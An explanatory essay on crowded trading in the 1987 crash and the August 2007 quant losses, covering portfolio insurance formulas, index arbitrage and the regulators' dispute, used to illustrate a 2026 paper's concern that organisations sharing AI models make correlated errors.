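# Crowded model-driven trading in October 1987 and August 2007, and what it shows about AI investors that share models

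## The two episodes and the question they raise about AI investors

Crowding, in finance, means that many investors hold similar positions that they would have to exit through the same market at the same time. It can go unnoticed until they start to leave. Two episodes in the US share market show what can happen then. In the crash of October 1987, institutions following a formula called portfolio insurance sold into a falling market. Over a few days in August 2007, funds that chose their shares by statistical model lost heavily. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about large language models, the AI systems trained on text that are behind chatbots. Traders who rely on similarly trained models may act alike, and then their mistakes do not cancel out. The paper also claims that if a company's investors, auditors and customers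 all consult the same AI models, they may all overlook the same problems in the company.

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The worst one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8 percent. Over four trading days US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate. The decline began the Wednesday before with fairly ordinary bad news: a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits from the financing of takeovers. The Task Force reported that the first price falls set off selling by users of portfolio insurance, who followed a formula for selling shares or index futures as prices fell and buying as they rose. The formula was meant to imitate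 a put option on the portfolio, which is a right to sell it at a price fixed in advance. A few mutual funds also had to sell to pay withdrawing investors, and other institutions sold because they expected both groups to keep selling. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) recounts that regulators later disagreed about how much of the fall portfolio insurance explained.

In August 2007, by contrast, the losses fell on market-neutral funds, which hold some shares and sell short an equal value of others so that general market moves should not affect them. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August these funds lost heavily, although share and bond markets moved relatively little. On Thursday the S&P 500, a broader index of US shares, fell nearly 3 percent and most of the funds lost more. On Friday the price moves behind the losses partly reversed. Press reports put the month's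 losses at 5 to 30 percent for some of the most consistently profitable funds. Within weeks, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more large funds had hurriedly closed out their positions, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments, and that the resulting price moves hurt every fund with a similar portfolio. They called the hypothesis tentative and their evidence indirect.

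### How one investor's sale becomes another's loss

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. If the seller sells at $50 and buys back at $40, the gain is $10 before costs; if the price goes to $60 instead, the loss is $10. Closing a short position therefore means buying, which was important in August 2007. When a market-neutral fund winds up its portfolio, it sells the shares it owned, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares it had sold short, which pushes their prices up. An index containing both may hardly move, but another fund with the same positions loses on both sides. Funds can have similar holdings without any contact between them, because they choose shares by similar factors, which are measurable traits such as price relative to book value.

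An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so an investor can trade the whole market in one step. Suppose an index stands at 300, each contract is worth $100 a point, and a pension fund with $30 million of shares that track the index sells 1,000 contracts. If the index falls to 270, the fund loses $3 million on its shares and gains $3 million on the contracts. Most portfolio insurers in 1987 preferred futures to shares, partly because futures were cheaper to trade and partly because several of the firms running the formulas had no access to their clients' shares. Their selling still reached the stock market through index arbitrage, in which traders buy index futures and sell the underlying shares, or the reverse, when their prices diverge.

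Someone who buys a future deposits collateral, called margin, instead of paying the full value, and the broker adjusts the account as the price moves. In the example above, a drop of 10 points takes $1,000 per contract out of the buyer's account, and the broker may demand that the buyer replace it, which is known as a margin call. According to Carlson, investors at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 1987 had an hour to meet a call made during the day, and the exchange collected from those who had lost before it credited those who had gained. If a customer does not pay, the broker can sell the position. Such a sale is one form of forced selling, which is selling that a formula, a lender, a risk limit or withdrawals require regardless of price.

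Leverage, the value of a fund's positions divided by its own capital, makes forced selling more likely. Khandani and Lo give the example of a portfolio with $100 million of shares held and $100 million sold short, on $25 million of capital. Its leverage is 8, so a $2 million gain is a return of 8 percent. Leverage magnifies losses equally. If the shares it holds fall by $2.5 million in value and the shares it has sold short rise by $2.5 million, the fund still has $200 million of positions but only $20 million of capital. Its leverage has risen to 10 even though it has made no trades. To return to 8, it must close $40 million of positions, a fifth of the total, whatever the market conditions.

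What this does to other investors depends on liquidity, which is how much can be traded quickly without moving the price much, and on price impact, the change in price caused by a trade of a given size. Ross and colleagues use a bare version of the relation in their simulated market:

$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta \cdot \frac{\text{net}_t}{N}$$

Here $P_t$ is the price in period $t$, $\text{net}_t$ is purchases minus sales, $N$ is the number of traders, and $\delta$ sets the price impact. If 100 traders together sell 50 more shares than they buy, the price falls by 50 cents when $\delta$ is 1 and by $5 when $\delta$ is 10.

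In a real market $\delta$ varies with who is willing to take the other side of a trade. Market makers do so for a living. A dealer might buy at $49.90 and sell at $50.10, earning 20 cents on each share that passes through. If the price falls by $1 while the dealer holds 10,000 shares, the dealer loses as much as it earns on 50,000. At the New York Stock Exchange in 1987, a single dealer, the specialist, had the duty of keeping an orderly market in each stock. By 2007 hedge funds were doing much of the same work without an official role. A fund that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners also supplies liquidity, but it stops when it has to cut its own positions.

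The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms described an "illusion of liquidity" in the 1987 market. There was enough liquidity for a few sellers, and investors adopted strategies that would have worked if few others had used them. Only 3 percent of US publicly traded shares changed hands during the crash, yet stocks lost $1 trillion in value. Some of that loss was a response to real news, but the figures suggest how little selling it takes to push prices down sharply.

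### Market discipline

Selling a company's shares is also one way outsiders restrain its managers. Market discipline is pressure on a firm from investors, lenders, buyers and auditors who can withdraw money, business or approval. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide it into monitoring, in which investors understand the firm's condition and the prices of its securities reflect their view, and influence, in which managers respond by fixing problems. Influence was clear in the extreme case of Penn Central, which had to file for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. But Bliss and Flannery found only weak and mixed evidence of influence on everyday decisions at US banks.

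The system that AI might spoil was already working poorly. Eling (2010) observes in *What do we know about market discipline in insurance?* that rating agencies badly underestimated risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Min (2015) points out in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* that creditors did not prevent the build-up of risk in banks.

Still, several checks can catch faults that one check would miss, provided they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a serious fault, and an auditor, a lender and a large customer each miss 100 of them. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only about one firm. If all three put the firms' documents through the same model and accept its answer, they will miss the same 100. Each checker catches 90 percent of the faults in both cases, so testing one checker alone would not reveal the difference. Partial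 overlap also does more harm than one might expect. If half of each checker's misses are common to all three, about 50 firms go undetected.

Independence can matter more than skill. Three much worse checkers, each missing 300 of the 1,000, would together miss only 27 if their errors were independent. A shared model can therefore leave more faults undetected than the separate judgements it replaces, even if it is better than each one. This doesn't justify using bad auditors, because they would probably raise more false alarms, and real checkers who read the same accounts are never fully independent.

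The same logic applies when judges vote or when a price averages their opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, survey the mathematical results by which many people, in suitable circumstances, decide better than one. The simplest of these results assumes that each person is right more often than wrong and that their votes are independent. For averages, Ross and colleagues give the variance of the combined error of $N$ judges as

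$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between any two. More judges shrink the left-hand term and leave $\rho\sigma^2$ where it was. With $\rho$ at zero, a hundred judges cut the variance to a hundredth; with $\rho$ at 0.5, they cut it roughly in half, and recruiting a thousand more would hardly help. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised a related idea in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker separately can leave everyone worse off once all of them use it, because their failures coincide.

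Investors made the same misjudgments as one another long before AI. In *Effective Market Discipline*, Susan Schmidt Bies (2003), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, described a case from pension accounting. US companies calculated the pension cost in their earnings from the long-run returns they expected on pension investments, which hid the actual returns. A footnote gave the market value of the assets and the present value of what the company owed. By late 2001 the footnote and the earnings figure often conflicted, and research by Federal Reserve staff found that share prices tended to follow the misleading earnings figure. Shares in the average company with such a pension plan may have been 5 to 10 percent too high. The footnote was public, but Bies wrote that too many analysts and investors "apparently could not be bothered" with it.

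### Selling together and misjudging together

This leaves two claims to test. The first is that traders who follow similar rules sell at the same time and drive down the prices they all get. The second is that investors, auditors and buyers who rely on a shared model overlook the same faults in a firm, and so stop being separate checks on it. A shared model here means an AI model, or a group of models with similar training, that several organisations rely on for the same kind of judgement. Neither claim requires herding, which is setting aside one's own information to follow what others do, because the parties may never look at each other.

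Investors can sell together without being wrong about any company, so 1987 and 2007 are evidence about shared selling but not about shared mistakes in judging companies. A portfolio insurance formula calculated orders from the level of the market. It did not assess whether a firm's accounts were sound, so we cannot use its record to judge how well such assessments hold up when many people share them. A fund that sells to meet a margin call may be right about what its shares are worth. The rebound on 10 August 2007 suggests that many of the preceding price moves had little to do with the companies themselves.

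The mechanisms also differ. Sellers hurt each other through the price, within minutes or days, and the damage is visible. Two auditors can miss the same fraud without affecting each other or moving any price, and their error may stay hidden for years. When it comes out, everyone who relied on the same judgement may sell at once, but the sale would not by itself establish that they had shared a misjudgement.

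Correlated errors are mistakes that different judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They also have causes other than a shared model. A good forgery, for example, fools careful people who use quite different methods. Evidence that parties misjudge together therefore has to include a comparison with how often they would have missed the same faults if they had worked separately.

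### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Trading records are the most direct evidence of what happened. For 1987, the Task Force collected transaction data from the stock, futures and options exchanges and spoke with hundreds of market participants, so it could determine who sold, how much and when. These records cannot show how far prices would have fallen without those sellers, which is largely what the regulators later argued about.

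Outsiders have much less evidence about August 2007. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds, their trading desks or their lenders, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on actual share prices to see how it would have done. In a second paper with the same main title, published in 2011, they added transactions data and simulated portfolios built on five factors. A reconstruction can show that a typical strategy would have lost money on the days when the funds did, but it cannot identify the seller or prove a motive. Disclosed holdings cover many funds at once but are only quarterly snapshots, so a crisis that lasts a few days in the middle of a quarter can leave only an indirect mark, as *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk* (2016) notes. Theory can identify the conditions under which sensible traders all sell at once, but not whether those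 conditions held in a given week.

All of that concerns investors selling together. Experiments with language models can also test whether they misjudge together, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Ross and colleagues set the true value of the asset in their simulated market and varied how many of the traders were language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct measure. Among the questions that two models both get wrong, it counts the share on which they give the same answer. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them at random, they will agree a third of the time, so agreement well above that is a sign of correlated errors. However, a multiple-choice question is very different from an audit, and a simulated trader has no lender or risk department. Experiments also can't show how many organisations depend on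 the same model for the same decision. Supervisors are better placed to find out, since they can ask the firms they oversee.

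## How portfolio insurance turned falling prices into orders to sell

Portfolio insurance started as a way to get the protection of a put option without buying one. An investor who owns a share and a put on it can lose only a limited amount and keeps any gain, less the price of the put. Around 1980, pension funds had difficulty buying this protection. Many shares had no traded puts, and a separate put on each share costs more than one put on the whole portfolio, because the shares' swings partly cancel out. Hayne Leland, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought of an alternative during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post's retelling of Peter Bernstein's book *Capital Ideas*. He would trade the portfolio itself so that it gained and lost as though it included a put.

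Portfolio insurance drew on a model of option prices that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 and Robert Merton refined. MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity* that, on certain assumptions, an investor who keeps adjusting a mixture of shares and cash gets exactly the same return as the owner of the option, which is the model's central step. Some investors had long sold after falls and bought after rises by instinct. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, points out that Leland wrote in 1980 that maxims such as "cut your losses" came close to the best strategy for some investors. Leland and his Berkeley colleague Mark Rubinstein offered a calculation of how much to buy or sell at each price.

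### The formula

To imitate one share of an index together with a put on it, the investor holds a fraction $N(d_1)$ of a share and keeps the rest of the money in cash, where

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

$S$ is the current level of the index, and $K$ is the floor, the minimum the investor wants to be sure of having at the end. $T$ is the time left in years, $r$ is the yearly interest rate on safe cash, and $\sigma$ is volatility, the standard deviation of the index's yearly returns. $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $N(d_1)$ is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below $d_1$, so it lies between 0 and 1. The investor holds almost a whole share when the index is far above the floor, and almost entirely cash when it is far below.

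Take an index at 100, a floor of 100, one year to run, 6 percent interest and 15 percent volatility. Then $d_1$ is 0.475 and $N(d_1)$ is about 0.68. A real put on these terms would cost $3.35, so a share and a put together would cost $103.35. The copy starts with the same sum, about $68 of it in shares and $35 in cash. If the index moved on the first day, the formula would call for these holdings:

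| Index level | Fraction of a share held | Value of shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.87 | $95 |
| 100 | 0.68 | $68 |
| 90 | 0.41 | $37 |
| 85 | 0.27 | $23 |

After a sudden drop from 100 to 90, the investor must sell 0.27 of a share at $90, which comes to about $24.50, or roughly 24 percent of the portfolio's starting value. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms reported that under the typical model, investors would sell more than 20 percent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 percent. The textbook formula with ordinary inputs therefore comes close to what vendors were doing.

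The response is sharper near the end of the period. With three months left instead of a year, the same drop cuts the holding from 0.59 to 0.12 of a share, a sale of about 80 percent. Real instructions could be nearly as drastic. The weekend before the crash, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares.

An investor who follows the formula sells low and buys high, so every reversal costs money. If the index goes from 100 to 90 and straight back, the investor sells 0.27 of a share at $90, buys it back at $100 and loses about $2.70. The real put would have cost $3.35 for the whole year.

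### From a test account to $60 billion

John O'Brien, who developed financial products at the brokerage A. G. Becker, heard the two professors explain their idea at a Berkeley symposium in October 1979. Becker found it too complex, so O'Brien suggested to the professors that they start a firm together. Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, or LOR, opened in Los Angeles in February 1981 with O'Brien as its only full-time employee. Becker gave it a test portfolio of $500,000, and in June, Honeywell and Gates Corporation each gave it $10 million of pension money to manage. *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), published two weeks after the crash, recounts the firm's history.

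At first, clients followed the formula by selling shares and buying Treasury bills. Index futures, which arrived in 1982, made this easier. In the example above, a fund can keep its whole share and sell futures on 0.32 of one, which leaves it exposed to the other 0.68. When the index falls to 90, the fund sells futures on another 0.27. The order is as large as it would be in shares, but it goes to the cheaper futures market. The theory requires continuous trading, which vendors could not do even in futures. Carlson notes that recalculating took time and each trade cost money, so they ran their models periodically and traded in batches.

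Futures also suited clients who wanted to stay in the market. On 30 March 1984 the manufacturer Manville put its entire $350 million pension fund into an LOR programme to protect it while keeping it fully invested. The same day Gates switched to futures and raised its stake to $100 million. By October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Task Force. That was only about 2 percent of the value of US shares, based on the Task Force's figures for share ownership, but the same market move could require the managers of much of this money to trade at once.

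Clients who felt protected also took more risk. The Task Force found that pension fund managers who adopted portfolio insurance typically put more money into shares as the market rose because they expected to be able to get out quickly if it fell. The formula also called for buying when prices rose. In the example, a rise from 100 to 110 calls for buying another $20 of shares. These purchases helped raise prices in 1987 and left the funds with more to sell in October.

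Shiller thought the growth of portfolio insurance looked like a fad. A search of business periodicals found one reference to it in 1980, six in 1985, 41 in 1986 and 36 in 1987 before the crash. He argued that if investors had taken up the idea as soon as the theory allowed, it should have appeared in 1972, when drafts of the Black-Scholes paper were circulating. He acknowledged that index futures did not exist then but thought a cruder version would have worked without them.

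He also doubted that the formula had caused all the selling attributed to it. In his survey of investors just after the crash, 5.5 percent of institutions said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 percent had some kind of stop-loss policy, a rule for selling after a fall. Some users of the formula might have sold anyway, which is a fair objection to treating every insured dollar as a new source of selling. But because his percentages count institutions rather than money, a few very large pension funds would barely affect them, even if those funds could move the market.

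### One method under several names

The vendors used a common method, partly licensed and partly copied. LOR managed some clients' money itself and leased its technology to companies that ran the programme themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, it managed $6 billion directly, and users of its system managed another $24 billion, out of an estimated $61 billion under all portfolio insurance techniques. About half of the insured money therefore followed one firm's system. That share is a rough estimate, because the article's figures for two users, $18 billion at the insurer Aetna and $9 billion at Wells Fargo, add up to more than $24 billion.

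Rivals such as J. P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan had their own systems, but these used the same underlying idea. *Portfolio Insulation* (Jacobs, 1983), a memo to the insurer Prudential by Bruce Jacobs, who worked in its pension business, reported that Kidder Peabody and Wilshire were following LOR with "the same basic methodology" under brand names such as "Portfolio Risk Control". Andy Constan, who analysed trading data for the Task Force as a 23-year-old from Salomon Brothers, writes of "LOR and its imitators" in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Neither account proves that the rivals' calculations matched in detail, but the danger did not depend on that, because any system that copies a put must sell as prices fall.

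The programmes differed in their floors, end dates and volatility estimates, and clients did not always follow them. The manager of a $65 million Kidder Peabody fund, which used LOR's strategy, moved entirely into cash on Friday 16 October and avoided the crash. The Auto Club of Southern California, with $110 million in an LOR programme, overrode the instruction to sell on Monday and waited for higher prices. These differences changed the size and timing of orders, but the programmes still called for selling as prices fell.

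Counting vendors would have overstated the variety of methods. The same mistake is possible with AI models if organisations buy from different suppliers whose products use the same licensed model or similarly trained ones. The portfolio insurers, however, shared only a trading rule.

### What fails when many investors use the formula

The Black-Scholes argument assumes that prices move without jumps, that trading costs nothing, that the investor knows the volatility, and that the investor's own sales do not move the price. A single small fund in a calm market can come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

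When many investors use the formula, the assumption about price impact is the first to fail. If a 10 percent fall requires selling 20 percent of each portfolio, $60 billion of insured shares produces $12 billion of sell orders. Those sales lower the price further, so the formula requires more selling. In the example, if the first round of selling pushes the index from 90 to 85, the investor must sell about $12 more of shares. MacKenzie and Bamford explain that traders call this a gamma trap because gamma is their name for how fast the required hedge changes as the price moves.

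Heavy selling can then make the price drop suddenly. If there are too few buyers at 98 or 95, the price may go from 100 to 90 with hardly any chance to trade in between. The copied portfolio would be worth about $96.50, while a share with a real put would be worth about $97.85. This gap of roughly $1.30 opens before the investor has sold anything, and later trades may not close it. The gap also grows much faster than the fall in price. After a sudden drop of 23 percent, the copied portfolio would be worth about $7 less than the share with the put.

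Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that the crash had undermined two preconditions of portfolio insurance, continuous prices and low trading costs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Firm Pioneered Portfolio Insurance*, Leland said that on 19 October LOR sold only about a third of the futures its strategy required. O'Brien had told the same newspaper that "you cannot hedge in markets where you cannot transact". San Diego Gas & Electric lost 17 to 20 percent of its $350 million pension portfolio, although its LOR programme was supposed to limit losses to 5 percent. Rubinstein maintained that most programmes had kept above their minimum returns, even if many did worse than expected. He was defending his own product, but one client's loss doesn't refute his claim about most programmes.

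The remaining weak point is volatility. The example's 15 percent is a guess about the coming year, and investors who sell into falls and buy into rises tend to make the swings larger. At 25 percent volatility, the put in the example would be worth about $7 instead of $3.35, so copying it should cost about twice as much as the client expected. The buyer of a real put pays a known price at the start and leaves that risk to the seller. In *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, Rubinstein (1985) defined true portfolio insurance as protection whose result depends only on the portfolio's final value, whatever happens on the way. A suitable put provides this, but a copied one does so only while the assumptions hold, which is part of why it looked cheaper.

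Tests on past prices could not have exposed the problem, because hardly anyone in the market was using the formula at the time. A fund could confirm that the method would have worked in the 1970s and still learn nothing about a fall in which tens of billions of dollars followed the same rule. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein, cited by MacKenzie and Bamford, calculated that the 29 percent drop in index futures on 19 October had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ under the bell-curve model behind Black-Scholes. That figure does not show how much of the drop the insurers' own selling caused. Six months after the crash, Leland and Rubinstein accepted in *Comments on the Market Crash* that economists would have to reject their standard model of the market if a few large traders had been responsible.

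### Warnings before the crash

Jacobs had described these weaknesses in his memo of 17 January 1983, when LOR had been managing money for less than two years. Sales might go through at worse prices than those that triggered them, and a wrong estimate of volatility could make the hedge fail. If a large number of investors used the technique, he wrote, price movements "would tend to snowball". He also objected that the vendors' simulations covered a decade in which shares had done badly, so any strategy that held a lot of cash would have looked good.

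Jacobs's argument about returns became public that August in the trade newspaper Pensions & Investment Age. He compared an insured portfolio with one that stayed in shares from 1928 to 1982 and concluded that insurance cost investors a great deal in the long run. O'Brien replied in a letter, *Research questioned* (1983), that Jacobs was "absolutely wrong". He pointed out that an investor who was fully in shares in August 1929 would have had 17 cents on the dollar by June 1932, and might not have waited another 50 years for the recovery. He also argued that most of the insured portfolio's shortfall came from a failure in 1933 caused by a flawed version of the technique, and that Jacobs had not tested LOR's version. In the same letter, he announced that Aetna had begun using LOR's strategy. O'Brien did not discuss snowballing, a danger Jacobs had raised in an internal memo that O'Brien may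 never have seen.

Jacobs later said that academic journals had rejected his criticism several times before the crash, on the advice of reviewers with ties to the portfolio insurance business. *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance* reports this as his account, and journals reject papers for many other reasons. Jacobs also argued in a book that LOR's early marketing had misled clients. Fridson, who reviewed the book, noted in a postscript that Jacobs had relied on selected quotations to make this charge.

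Other critics worried about whipsaw, the loss from selling into a fall and buying back after a rebound. According to the Los Angeles Times, LOR replied that such losses would be small and were part of the "premium" for the insurance. In 1987 the economist Sanford Grossman argued that copied options, unlike traded ones, have no market price from which others can learn how much selling to expect. Carlson recounts that on 12 October, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" in a falling market.

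Investors who can predict forced selling could limit the fall in prices by buying, but they may make more by selling first and buying back later at a lower price, as some did in October. Jacobs had expected the insurers' snowballing trades to push prices too high or too low, which would reward anyone who traded the other way. Shiller made a similar point after the crash: by turning a habit into a published formula, the insurers had made their behaviour easier to predict, and "tactical asset allocation" programmes already aimed to do the opposite.

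## What the trading records of October 1987 show

Most of what we know about who sold in October 1987 comes from databases that the staff of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms built in about two months. (Its report is often called the Brady Report, after its chairman, Nicholas Brady.) For futures and options, the staff had every transaction, identified by customer, and the end-of-day positions of all large traders. For shares, they had the trades of broker-dealers and large institutions, and every order that went through the Designated Order Turnaround (DOT) system, which sent orders electronically to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange.

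The published tables leave out individual investors, institutional accounts that traded less than $10 million in a day, and some large trades by broker-dealers. On Monday 19 October the institutions in the tables sold less than $8 billion of shares, while sales on the whole exchange came to about $21 billion, so more than half of the selling is missing from the tables. The futures tables are more complete, covering 65 to 78 percent of each day's sales. The staff also had no data on block traders, firms that buy large parcels of shares from institutions and normally provide some of the market's buying power.

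### The backlog by Friday's close

The decline began with two pieces of news, not with selling by the insurers. At 8:30 on Wednesday 14 October the government announced an August trade deficit of $15.7 billion. Traders sold dollars, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent for the first time in two years, which made shares look less attractive than bonds. The takeover-tax bill hurt risk arbitrageurs, who buy shares in companies they expect to be taken over. They started to sell these shares, which had led the market up.

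Portfolio insurers became important around midday, when the Dow fell 45 points in an hour. The Task Force attributed that drop mainly to their futures sales. Over the next four trading days they sold much more:

| Date | Change in the Dow | Futures contracts sold by insurers | Value | Share of identified volume, excluding market makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 Oct | −95 | 3,460 | $0.5 billion | 14% |
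| Thu 15 Oct | −57 | 6,413 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Fri 16 Oct | −108 | 14,627 | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Mon 19 Oct | −508 | 34,446 | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tue 20 Oct | +102 | 26,146 | $2.8 billion | 38% |

By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 percent. The Task Force calculated that the insurers' models required at least $12 billion of sales by then, and that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. The $12 billion is a rough figure based on the low estimate of insured money, and the high estimate gives $18 billion. On either estimate, most of the selling that Friday's prices required was still to come on Monday, whatever happened over the weekend.

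A few mutual fund groups had a backlog too. On Friday their customers withdrew $750 million more than the groups raised by selling shares, and more withdrawal requests arrived over the weekend.

Other traders could see that the insurers were behind on their selling, which gave them a reason to sell first. The Task Force reported that four aggressive trading institutions sold over $600 million of shares between them on Friday, at a time when an investor trading $10 million a day counted as active. It concluded that such traders had made the decline worse.

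The tables only partially support that conclusion. Trading institutions as a group sold $1.4 billion of shares on Friday and bought $1.1 billion. On Monday they sold $2.6 billion of futures and bought $4.5 billion. Traders who sold early and bought back at lower prices would produce this pattern, but so would traders who were just active on both sides of the market. The transaction data alone cannot show why a trader sold, though some traders may have explained their motives in interviews with the Task Force.

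### How index arbitrage carried the selling to New York

The insurers sold mostly in Chicago, where the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded the main index future. An index future normally costs slightly more than the shares in the index, because the interest its buyer earns on the money not yet spent usually exceeds the dividends missed. Suppose the index is at 280 and the future should be at 281, but heavy selling pushes it to 276. An arbitrageur can buy the future at 276 and sell the shares at 280. The two prices must meet when the contract expires, so the arbitrageur locks in about 5 points before costs, the difference between 276 and 281. The purchase supports the futures price, while the sale pushes share prices down. An insurer's order in Chicago thus leads to a sale of shares in New York by an arbitrageur who may have no opinion about the market.

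This went wrong on Monday morning, when specialists in New York had so many sell orders that many of them delayed opening their stocks. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, found that 95 stocks making up 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500 had not opened by 10:00, as Carlson recounts. The published index still used Friday's closing prices for these stocks. Futures had opened on time and much lower, so they seemed far too cheap. Before the opening, arbitrageurs had put in orders to sell about $250 million of shares, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the stocks opened, their prices had already fallen to the level of the futures, so the arbitrageurs sold for less than they expected. At about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, which started a rally that lasted about an hour.

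The insurers' selling then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 2:00 they sold about 10,000 futures contracts, worth $1.3 billion, and about $900 million of shares. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One institution, a portfolio insurance client, had decided around 10:30 that it had too much to sell through futures alone. It began selling baskets of shares as well, in 13 waves of almost $100 million each, and had sold just under $1.1 billion when it stopped at about 2:00.

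Over the whole of Monday, arbitrageurs sold $1.7 billion of shares while buying futures. Other computerised basket sales came to $2.3 billion. The Task Force thought most of these were portfolio insurers' orders that had moved to New York because futures had become so cheap. Some investors who would have bought shares probably bought the cheaper futures instead, though nobody could measure how many.

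The specialists could not absorb selling on this scale. The Task Force estimated that together they had at most $3 billion to spend at the start of Monday. They bought about $486 million more than they sold that day, though some sold more than they bought. The insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion between Wednesday and Tuesday. The Task Force called this mismatch the "illusion of liquidity".

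### When the link broke

After about 2:00 on Monday, delays in DOT made it risky for arbitrageurs to sell baskets of shares, because they could not tell what price they would get. Many stopped trading, which left futures without some of their most reliable buyers. The institution selling in waves also stopped at about that time. Shares recovered for a while, and the Dow was back at 2,000 by 2:45. But insurers sold another 6,000 contracts in the last hour and a half of futures trading, and the futures price fell to 20 points below the index. Investors who might have bought shares saw that gap and held back. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

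On Tuesday the exchange barred broker-dealers from using DOT for index arbitrage for their own accounts. Futures rose at the opening and then fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15. At the lowest point, the futures price implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself was above 1,700. The Task Force compared the futures price to a "billboard" on which investors could read that shares had further to fall. Besides the missing arbitrage, the market suffered from false rumours that the Chicago exchange's clearinghouse was in trouble, which frightened off some buyers. The rumours came after two investment banks had to wait until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion the clearinghouse owed them.

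The Chicago exchange then suspended futures trading from 12:15 until just after 1:00. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, and lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The Task Force attributed the rise to the insurers' absence and the disappearance of the billboard. That is plausible, but one short halt on a chaotic day is weak evidence. A committee appointed by the exchange attributed Tuesday's recovery to companies' announcements of share buybacks and to the Federal Reserve's promise to support the banks. The timing fits a later rally better than the one during the halt, because the largest companies announced buybacks early in the afternoon and the Dow rose 170 points between 2:00 and 3:30.

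Both sides agreed that the markets behaved worst when arbitrage stopped. This counts against banning index arbitrage, a popular proposal at the time. It is weaker support for portfolio insurance, because the insurers were among the heaviest sellers of futures when the arbitrageurs had stopped buying them.

### The dispute over the cascade

The idea that the insurers' futures sales and index arbitrage reinforced each other became known as the cascade theory. The Task Force's account gave portfolio insurance a prominent role but also included mutual funds and traders who sold in anticipation. According to Carlson, the SEC's staff thought the strategy had done damage because the insurers concentrated their selling in short periods, and because other investors were less willing to buy when they could not tell how much more selling the formulas would require.

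The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, disagreed. For the agency's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), CFTC staff worked with SEC staff to survey major broker-dealers and the institutions that ran hedging programmes, and collected the times of their trades. They also recalculated the S&P 500 to reduce the effect of out-of-date prices. This removed much of the apparent gap between futures and share prices on Monday morning, so the futures market had not been leading the stock market down as it had seemed to.

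The CFTC staff then checked whether the timing of trades showed a cascade. The insurers sold persistently throughout Monday, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the sharpest falls in futures prices. Arbitrageurs sold about 38 million shares, only 6 percent of the exchange's volume, and sold much less after 2:00, although the worst of the fall came later. Program selling unrelated to futures was larger, at nearly 52 million shares. The staff concluded that the selling came from "a massive change in investors' perceptions".

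These figures are good evidence that index arbitrage did not drive Monday's fall, but weaker evidence that portfolio insurance did not. If the Task Force was right, insurers caused the sale of most of the 52 million shares that the CFTC staff treated as a separate source of selling. Prices also collapsed in the afternoon without arbitrage, which fits the Task Force's account that futures fell faster because the arbitrageurs had gone. And if traders sell because they expect insurers to sell later, prices fall before the insurers' orders arrive, so the steepest fall need not coincide with the heaviest insurance selling.

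The CFTC's point about what happened afterwards is harder to answer. A price that falls only because some investors are forced to sell should recover once they finish. Yet the Dow fell 157 points on 26 October, with no reported index arbitrage, and closed only 55 points above its close on the 19th. Shares may already have been too expensive, and the forced selling may have caused them to fall in a day instead of over weeks or months. The Task Force and the CFTC staff could both be partly right, since the Task Force was mainly trying to explain why prices fell so fast and the CFTC staff were asking why they ended up lower.

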